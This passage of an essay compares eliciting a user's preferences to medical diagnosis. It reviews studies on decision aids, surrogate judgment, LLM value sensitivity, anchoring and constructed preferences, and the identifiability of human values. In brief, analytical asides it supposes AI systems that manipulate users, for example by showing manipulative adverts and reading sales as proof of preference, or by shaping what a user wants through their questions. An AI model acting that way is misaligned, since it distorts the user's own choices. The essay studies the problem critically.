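2. In "option talk", the doctor goes through the benefits, risks and side effects of each option, including doing nothing for now where that is feasible, and watches how the patient reacts.
3. In "decision talk", the doctor asks whether the patient is ready to decide or would like a recommendation. If neither, they go back to the options.

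When a patient asks for advice, the doctor should give it, but only after checking what matters to the patient. If the patient's choice seems to conflict with their stated priorities, the doctor should say so and encourage them to think again. The doctor doesn't need to probe further when an informed patient's choice fits those priorities.

Explaining the options also helps a doctor find out what a patient wants. Suppose a man with angina asks to have his artery opened. He may want to prevent a heart attack or to climb the stairs without pain, and he would make the same request either way. The doctor tells him that the procedure can relieve pain but won't prevent a heart attack. If he loses interest, he was probably worried about a heart attack, but if he still wants it, the pain probably matters more. The assistant could do the same with Ana by describing how a new job, a promotion and a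 transfer would each affect her pay, her title and who she reports to. If she asks three questions about the transfer, she may be interested in one, which wasn't clear from her opening request.

Mulley and colleagues' procedure is still open to some of the errors of ordinary diagnosis. The doctor can anchor on the provisional guess, and one who knows that only 7% of patients give priority to keeping the breast could easily overlook a woman who does. The doctor's description of the options may also help form the preference that the doctor then records.

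### What decision aids change

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out a choice, gives evidence about the options and helps people work out how much each feature matters to them. Mulley and Elwyn both had professional ties to organisations that make such aids, but other researchers have tested them extensively. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 randomised trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants.

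| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of the decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that fits the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No detectable difference | 22 |

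The third row means that if 40 of every 100 patients would normally make an informed choice that fits their values, 70 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result, but high confidence in the results for knowledge and regret. Consultations ran 1.5 minutes longer when doctors used the aid with the patient, and took no extra time when the patient used it beforehand.

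Better-fitting choices didn't reduce regret, perhaps because people rarely regret passing up an option they never heard of. Susan felt no regret until she talked to her friend. A decision aid tells every patient about the alternatives, which may prevent some bad choices but also gives people something to regret. If this is right, regret is a poor measure of preference misdiagnosis, and satisfaction ratings for an AI assistant would have the same flaw. The trials that measured fit compared choices with values, which is closer to what Mulley and colleagues want to know.

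### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. This is called substituted judgment. Researchers can test how well it works by giving people hypothetical scenarios while they can still speak for themselves, then comparing their answers with a relative's predictions, a check that isn't available for most preference diagnoses.

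*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of a patient and a relative or other representative. The representatives correctly predicted the patient's treatment preferences 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

A later review by Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. The review casts some doubt on the finding that discussion doesn't help. In one study of 300 pairs, relatives were more often right if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care, although research on 2,750 couples found no benefit from planning conversations. The 100% figure came from an experiment with only 14 pairs,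 in which all the relatives who saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard a description. The relatives may simply have needed a clearer idea of the condition they were making predictions about.

People also overestimate how well they know their partner's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed the answers of 667 Swiss adults over 50 whose partners had completed the same questionnaire. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but they gave exactly the right answer only 35% to 81% of the time, depending on the question. Those who felt surer tended to be more accurate.

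The partners averaged 1.9 correct answers on three questions about medical treatment. About 95% of respondents would refuse life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to recover their faculties, 63% would want resuscitation in their current health, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. A stranger who guessed the majority view each time would therefore average about 2.2. The comparison is a little unfair because the partners could also answer "don't know", which probably lowered their score. Still, decades together seem to improve a partner's guesses surprisingly little over simply knowing what most people want.

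### Predicting wishes from a person's own writing

This is roughly the argument for a patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then use the results to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. Critics object that the patient would get the treatment favoured by people of the same age or religion, which may have nothing to do with the patient's own values.

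Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personal version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would be a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts and other records to produce the answer the patient would have given. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), their reply to critics, still describes the P4 as a hypothetical program.

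The main objection from 2026 is that the program would be either unnecessary or unhelpful (Marchegiani, 2026, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*). If the patient discussed life support with her sister by email, her family could read the email. Training a model on it would lose the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would fill the gap with patterns from its general training, perhaps linking her taste in horror films to other people's views on life support. It would then be guessing, as the older predictor did, but in the patient's own style, which makes the guess look better founded than it is.

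Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records. The program would return her exact words with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Her family and doctors would then interpret them. Some of the other critics Marchegiani cites point out that rewording the prompt can change a language model's answer, and others argue that the effort would be better spent helping people record their wishes while they can.

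Supporters of the P4 reply that the existing arrangement is also poor. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that relatives are often wrong and find the responsibility very stressful, and that in many cases no treatment is clearly best medically. To show that accurate prediction is possible, they have cited an experiment in which language models inferred people's preferences correctly 84% of the time. Marchegiani answers that those models were given an interview with the person to read, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of miscellaneous text through training. That is a good reason not to apply the 84% to the P4. The 84% also can't be compared with the relatives' 68%, because the questions were different.

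Marchegiani's dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. A woman may never have mentioned life support but have written about nursing her father, hating hospitals and dreading dependence. No single remark shows what she would want, but together they should shift the odds, just as several vague symptoms can point to one disease. Combining them requires knowing something about how such remarks relate to other people's treatment choices. Marchegiani would object that this relies on population statistics instead of the patient's values. But doctors' likelihoods also come from other patients, and the resulting diagnosis is still about the individual patient. Whether inferring someone's values this way is respectful is a separate question from whether the inference is accurate.

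Relatives seem open to the idea. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor, but they wanted to decide how much weight to give it. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. Ana's situation is easier because she can speak for herself. If her assistant finds an old message in which she complains about her manager, it can show her the message and ask whether she still feels that way.

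### When the patient says it outright

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how language models respond when a patient states a preference instead of leaving it to be inferred. Four models gave recommendations on two cases drawn from the notes of an American health programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Each combination was run once, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

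| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |

The last column covers only the eight statements that should clearly shift treatment in one direction or the other. Statements about risk and about quality of life had the largest effects. In every trial that included a stated preference and produced a usable answer, the models reported taking the patient's values into account.

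Basu describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible, but the study's own formula, which divides the change by four points, gives 13% to 27%. Even these percentages understate how responsive the models were, because a model that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction. DeepSeek-R1 moved more than half that distance.

It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same first tests whether or not he likes taking risks, so a small change could be correct. The direction of the changes is more informative, although a model that already gives cautious advice has little room to become more cautious. The study ran only two cases, once each, and no doctor checked the ratings, so it can't establish that the models underweight what patients tell them.

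A model's assurance that it considered the patient's values is little evidence of how much those values affected its answer, since models gave that assurance whether their answers changed a lot, a little or not at all. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more strongly to the patient's values in the chest case. Telling it to list those values before recommending anything slightly reduced the average change, from 0.67 to 0.58 points. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the change to 0.92, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

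### The elicitor's own priorities

The models in Basu's study disagreed before any patient had stated a preference. On the chest case, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation at 4, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each rated theirs at 2. A patient who doesn't state her values therefore gets advice that reflects someone else's values.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure those values. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and gave them to 12 language models and 25 American physicians. In one dilemma, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and letting the patient go. Physicians labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing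 good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each principle carried in a model's or physician's choices. If *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here *Δ<sub>v</sub>* measures how much better the first option serves principle *v* than the second, on a scale from −2 to 2, and *w<sub>v</sub>* is that principle's weight. A model that keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever else is at stake, gets a high weight for autonomy. The researchers converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100, so a model that treated all four principles equally would give each one 25%.

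Physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. These shares depend on how physicians labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled them, the models furthest from the panel were mostly the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The physicians were also volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals.

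Every case in the audit stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted, so a low weight for autonomy can't be due to a failure to find out. In Mulley and colleagues' formula, *T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)*, both diagnoses can be right and the treatment can still be wrong for the patient if *f* gives too little weight to *D<sub>P</sub>*. For example, an assistant might correctly conclude that Ana wants to get away from her manager and still steer her towards a promotion in the same team, because it puts career progress above comfort. An elicitor's priorities might also affect which wants it thinks of, but the audit didn't test that.

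Doctors can badly misjudge what patients value, so agreement with physicians isn't the right target either. Gemini 3 Pro's priorities were among the closest to the physicians', but in Basu's study it changed its recommendations least when patients stated a preference.

The models were also much more uniform than the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Each model answered every case ten times, and 11 of the 12 typically gave the same recommendation all ten times, even though their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. They were at least as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Susan could have got a different recommendation from a second surgeon, but a patient who asks the same model again will probably get the same answer.

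## Whether there is a settled preference to find

Susan's cancer existed before she met her surgeon, and the surgeon's questions could not have changed it. But she may not yet have had a preference about treatment, because she had never compared surgery with hormone therapy. The argument's first premise, that what a person wants is partly hidden, assumes that the preference already exists. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while being asked, so how the question is put can influence it. If many preferences are constructed, the elicitor helps to create what it is trying to diagnose.

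In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on whether people have settled preferences. At one end, people hold settled values on every question, and the elicitor only has to ask clearly and write down the answer. At the other, people hold a few basic values and have to work out their answer to anything more specific. In between, they have firm views on some parts of a question and none on the rest. An assistant that offers arguments is interfering if a person's values are settled, but a person who still has to work them out will, without help, give whatever answer comes to mind first.

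Ana's preferences could be settled on some matters and unformed on others. She may know that she dreads meetings with her manager, but never have considered how much salary she would give up to avoid them.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, uses an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. In the first umpire's view, a value exists, like body temperature, and people report it as well as they can. Comparing preference elicitation to diagnosis assumes this view. Slovic thinks the evidence better fits the third umpire's view, that people construct values when asked for them.

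### When the method of asking changes the answer

Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they price them. He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using bets played with 25-cent chips.

| | If you win | If you lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 chances in 12 of gaining 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 of losing 24 chips |
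| Long shot | 2 chances in 12 of gaining 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 of losing 5 chips |

Both bets, the safer one and the long shot, are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

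A person who consistently puts a higher price on one bet but prefers the other can lose money without playing either. Say he prices the long shot at 16 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 16, lets him swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. He has no bet and 8 fewer chips, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

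Economists tried to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the research, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ana won't get that kind of training, since most people change jobs only a few times. The training may also just teach people to be consistent, rather than reveal what they wanted all along.

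The main cause seems to be that asking people for a price makes them think about money. In a 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from people pricing the long shot too high relative to their choices. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling: offered choices such as $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, people took the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

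If the assistant asks Ana, "What salary would it take to keep you here?", pay may count for more in her answer than it would if she were choosing between two actual jobs. The assistant can't simply trust a choice between jobs either. Slovic points out that calling a price too high relative to a choice doesn't mean the choice shows the person's true preference.

### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

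In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then gave the most they would pay for it. A random draw could make either answer binding, so they had a reason to take both seriously. The table compares students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth with those whose numbers were in the highest fifth.

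| Product | Lowest fifth would pay | Highest fifth would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that social security numbers are effectively random, so the two groups should have had the same tastes. Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Later experiments of this kind have often found weaker effects.

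The prices were still orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number can influence a person's first answer, and the person then keeps later answers consistent with that answer.

The students might have been unsure what the products were worth, so the next experiments used something people could judge for themselves. In one, 132 participants listened to a 30-second shriek through headphones. Some then had to say whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine trials, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds,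 and the gap between them did not shrink with experience.

Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting number either. When participants bid against others who had seen the same number, bids within each group converged, but the difference between groups remained. People who had started from 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per sound, while those who had started from a dollar earned 59 cents.

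The first number also had more influence than the latest one. Ariely and colleagues played three different sounds to 44 students and asked about one amount per sound, either 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order or the reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started at 90 asked for 63. If the students had treated the numbers as information about the sounds, the order should not have mattered.

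In another experiment, people with social security numbers above the median demanded $5.76 on average to hear an unpleasant sound, compared with $3.55 for the rest. But when they ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no detectable difference to where they placed it. They seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how unpleasant the sound was, but not of how much money would make up for it.

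### Who is anchoring

In the medical studies, the doctor anchored and gave the evidence too little weight, whereas in these experiments the person answering the question anchors, which changes the answers used as evidence.

One simple way to represent this is to let *v* be the answer a person would give without any prompting, *a* the number in the question, and *k* the pull of that number:

$$\text{answer} = v + k\,(a - v)$$

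In the shriek experiment, raising the first number by 40 cents raised the average price by about 20 cents. In the experiment with three sounds, an 80-cent difference in the first number raised the first price by 39 cents. Both results put *k* at about one half.

Suppose the pull is that strong for salaries, and that Ana would say she needs $60,000 to move if no one suggested a number first. She will say $50,000 if the assistant first asks whether she would move for $40,000, and $70,000 if it first asks about $80,000. The real effect may well be smaller, because Ana knows roughly what her job pays, and Ariely and colleagues expect a number to affect people's answers mainly when it falls within the range they already find acceptable.

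An assistant that follows Bayes' rule perfectly will still misjudge what a user wants unless it allows for the effect of its own question. Ignoring the user's answers is a separate problem that can occur even when the questions are perfectly neutral, so the two need different tests. A transcript can show that the assistant ignored Ana's answers, but not how much the assistant's number influenced them, because nobody knows what she would have said otherwise, and her later answers will probably be consistent with the first. To measure that influence, a tester would have to give different numbers to different users at random and compare their answers.

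A doctor's questions can also distort a patient's answers. A patient asked "the pain spreads to your arm, doesn't it?" may agree too readily. But the question doesn't affect the patient's arteries, and a later test can show that they are clear.

### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Even if Ana's answers never depended on the wording, they would not by themselves reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* says how good each action is for the person in each situation. A planner *p* turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

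$$p(R) = \pi$$

where *π*, the person's policy, says what they would do in every situation. The trouble is that many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same *π*. Here are four explanations that would fit everything Ana does.

| What Ana values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| More money, among other things | Fairly sensibly, with some ordinary biases |
| The exact opposite | By reliably doing what a sensible person with the opposite values would do |
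| Performing exactly the actions she performs | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | She acts as she does whatever her values are |

The second explanation works because two minus signs cancel. Define a reversed planner −*p* that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Watching Ana for longer won't help. All four explanations would still fit even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

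Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce everything Ana does. The third and fourth explanations need almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only adds the minus signs. The sensible explanation must also specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how large each one is. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour explanations that nobody believes.

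This last step is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest available in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated, partly because people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The problem also affects the Bayesian calculations. The likelihoods for the salary question were based on assumptions about how people with a given want behave. A doctor can check the corresponding figures for a disease by using a test to establish which patients have it, but there is no comparable group of people whose motives have been confirmed by an independent test.

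Armstrong and Mindermann give a less absurd example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he has one unlikely pair of cards. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may love Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

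An observer who could see how Alice made her decision might be able to tell whether she wanted to win or lose. She wanted to win if she estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances were good, and to lose if she estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called because they were bad. But the observer would first have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob, and that is another problem of interpretation. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but only because people already assume a great deal about how others behave.

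### Bias or taste

Armstrong has looked for the assumptions people use to make these judgments. His blog post *Three anchorings* compares three ways of changing what someone will pay for chocolates: the buyer hears an irrelevant number, the seller is either polite or very rude, or the chocolates taste either delicious or disgusting. The behaviour has the same form each time, because one detail changes and the price changes with it. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, while the effect of rudeness is open to debate.

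Another post, *Normative assumptions*, adds a version in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer and the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational for the buyer's price to change. He explains that people have a shared sense of what should matter to someone, and they think that insults and public humiliation matter but a random number doesn't.

Ana's case resembles the one with the rude seller. She might do the same work for less money under a kinder manager. Most people would say that how a manager treats her is a good reason to want a different job, but an assistant that considered only the work and the pay could treat this preference as irrational and try to correct for it.

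Armstrong proposes building this shared understanding into the machine. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he argues that people use much the same mental machinery to understand themselves and each other. If a man turns red, shouts and throws a punch, nearly everybody will conclude that he is angry, and he will probably agree. The machine would therefore treat one person's judgment of another's wants and mistakes as informative. Observation can't prove this assumption, but the assumption would rule out the idea that Ana is trying to be poor and failing.

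The proposal has several problems, some of which Armstrong raises himself:

- People's accounts of themselves are inconsistent, and different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.
- What people call their goals may only be signals to others. A commenter on Armstrong's post notes that an outsider couldn't tell whether anger was a passing tantrum, a joke or a threat to kill.
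- A person might really enjoy something that everyone else considers a bias. Another commenter imagines someone who likes being anchored and would pay for it.

Agreement may also be lower than Armstrong expects in realistic cases. Buying chocolates after reading out a social security number is an unusually clear example. The physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study could hardly agree on the biases in a medical case, and people seem unlikely to agree much more about a stranger's reasons for leaving a job.

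*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming instead that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. An elicitor would then give more weight to a decision Ana considered for a month than to one she made in a hurry. This assumption would also exclude the reversed explanation, since someone who reliably defeats her own aims isn't using her abilities reasonably. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also notes that language models seem to learn a good deal about concepts such as helpfulness from human text. They may therefore already have many of the assumptions Armstrong wants to supply, including the wrong ones.

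### What could play the part of an autopsy

A claim about what someone wants needs a standard of correctness, or nobody could call it a misdiagnosis. Four standards seem plausible, but each can mislead.

| Standard | Evidence that Ana wants to get away from her manager | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | She says the same thing next month | An arbitrary first question shaped her answer, and she has stayed consistent with it |
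| Prediction of later choices | She turns down a raise that would keep her in the team | She stays for years because job-hunting exhausts her, so "she'll stay" is always a correct prediction |
| Endorsement on reflection | She still agrees after considering the alternatives | The assistant chose the arguments and talked her into it |
| Regret | She moves and is glad she did | She makes a sensible move, the new firm collapses, and she regrets it |

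Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured stability directly. They repeatedly asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they drank. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

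On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more conflicting considerations. Simple AI models had error rates 5% to 16% higher when predicting the choices of participants whose answers were unstable than of those whose answers were stable.

Those changes had different causes. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations over time, while others seemed to answer partly at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they conclude that it is hard to tell from choices alone why people changed their minds. People may therefore change their answers because they have thought carefully, or keep giving the same answers because of an early accident.

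A more basic weakness of prediction is that all four explanations of Ana's behaviour predict it perfectly, although they disagree completely about her values. A machine can also make its predictions come true. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from the sales that people really like the product.

Endorsement on reflection comes closest to Mulley and colleagues' definition of a correct preference diagnosis, which is what the patient would choose if fully informed. But what people endorse on reflection depends on who presents the arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Participants disagreed about the right answer, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. People also adapt to what is available. After ten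 years under bad managers, Ana might sincerely conclude that all offices are like that and that only money is worth asking for.

Regret is more useful if the elicitor asks what the person regrets. *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about a decision, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it". If the new firm collapses, Ana may wish she had stayed without thinking she misjudged what she wanted. The absence of regret is weaker evidence, since the trials of decision aids found better-fitting choices but no detectable difference in regret.

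None of these standards is as good as a pathologist's report, but they tend to fail for different reasons. If Ana gives the same answer to a differently worded question a month later, turns down an offer of more money to stay, and still holds her view after learning that transfers are possible, the assistant has good grounds for its conclusion. Doctors sometimes have to work this way too. They diagnose a migraine from the pattern of symptoms because no blood test or scan can confirm it.

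A preference that the assistant influenced early in the conversation could still pass all of these tests. The best way to check for this influence is to randomly assign similar people to different methods of questioning and compare the preferences they end up with. If the preferences differ by method, the questioning is partly responsible for the answers, even though each person sounds consistent.

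### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think these difficulties come from aiming at preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a preference is only an ordering of options that people derive from their reasons and values. In its three-stage model, a person evaluates the options in several separate ways, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. Ana might evaluate two jobs by pay, standing and the people she would work with. Her final ranking doesn't show these evaluations, so it won't help the assistant if it turns out that she would report to her old manager in the new job.

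*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same objection, that a preference ordering doesn't record why someone holds it, and adds that preferences mix values with other signals, such as addiction. Economists and philosophers have tried to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias, but *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that this requires an outside standard. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same problem.

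The second stage of the model can also fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. An elicitor that keeps asking until it gets a ranking may create that ranking through its questions.

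Preferences also change. If Ana becomes interested in a transfer after learning that transfers are possible, the assistant can say that she is better informed. But if she takes up painting and stops caring about her career, her new preferences aren't more correct than her old ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, accepts that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed choice, and lets their values develop without manipulating them.

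These standards cover how the assistant should behave towards Ana, but not which jobs it should look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that such a system must still learn each user's preferences, and that a simple scale of better and worse is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The critique therefore mainly changes what the assistant should look for. The comparison with medicine already fits the critique fairly well in this respect, because the hypotheses about Ana are reasons for wanting a job, just as a doctor's hypotheses are explanations of the symptoms.

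### Governing how preferences change

A more radical proposal makes the change in preferences itself the thing to control. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that an AI system can't avoid influencing what its users want. Their model describes a conversation in steps:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

At step *t*, *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences and *b* their beliefs. The system's action is *a*, and *m* is how it presents information and asks questions. All of these can affect what the person wants and believes at the next step. A question can therefore change what Ana wants and believes, whereas in the earlier calculations it could only change the assistant's beliefs.

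The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

1. It should not create lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
2. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
3. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some reference policy.
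4. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The fifth constraint clearly implies that Ana's assistant should avoid resigning on her behalf while it is still unsure. The others are harder to apply. A successful manipulator would satisfy the second, because the person would look back with the preferences the manipulator gave them. The third is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires estimating how Ana's preferences would have developed without the assistant, which nobody can observe for a single person.

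The constraints can also conflict. In the Toronto trial, information about the treatments made angina patients less likely to want a procedure. The third constraint might rule out such a large and rapid shift, even though the patients' beliefs had become more accurate. That depends largely on whether the designer counts a wish for a particular treatment as a preference or as a consequence of beliefs.

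Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave the measures, the limits and the reference policy open, and that people will disagree about which changes are improvements. They note that leaving preferences alone is a poor standard when addiction or discrimination has shaped them. Their paper contains no experiment, so it is more useful for identifying what designers have to decide than for showing that the approach works.

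### What survives of the comparison

The first premise is only partly right, because what a person wants is partly hidden and partly unformed, and the mix varies from question to question. Ana's distress at work may be as real before the conversation as a patient's pain, even if she makes up a figure on the spot when asked what salary would make her put up with it.

The methods of diagnosis carry over well when the preference already exists. The assistant can form hypotheses, ask questions that distinguish between them, and find out that it was wrong. When the preference is still unformed, a question is closer to a treatment than to a test because it can shape the preference. The assistant then needs a reason to think its questions help Ana work out what matters to her, and Mulley and colleagues' advice to explain the options first becomes more important. The assistant should explain the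 options before asking her to put a price on any of them, and record the order in which it described them.

Premature closure is also more dangerous here than in medicine. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses heart failure doesn't cause it, and the real disease will usually keep producing symptoms. But if the assistant decides that Ana wants money and asks only about money, she may start to see her problem as one about money, and her answers would then seem to confirm the assistant's mistake. Ariely and colleagues studied prices, so it remains a guess that the same thing happens with people's reasons for leaving a job.

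## Assistance games

The doubts about settled preferences matter a great deal for assistance games, which usually assume such preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard version, known as CIRL.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this to build an assistant. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring coffee to the person. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches teaches it less well than someone who explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is and lets it try. CIRL addresses the first flaw by making the person's reward the robot's only objective,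 and the second by treating the person and the robot as players in a game.

### The parts of the game

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Her present job, the vacancies, the applications sent so far |
| *A<sup>H</sup>*, *A<sup>R</sup>* | The actions open to the human and to the robot | What Ana can say or do; what the assistant can ask or do |
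| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The chance that an application leads to an offer |
| *Θ* | The possible reward parameters; the true one is *θ*, and only the human observes it | Money, recognition, or distance from her manager |
| *R* | The reward for each state, pair of actions and *θ* | How good each result is for Ana, given what she wants |
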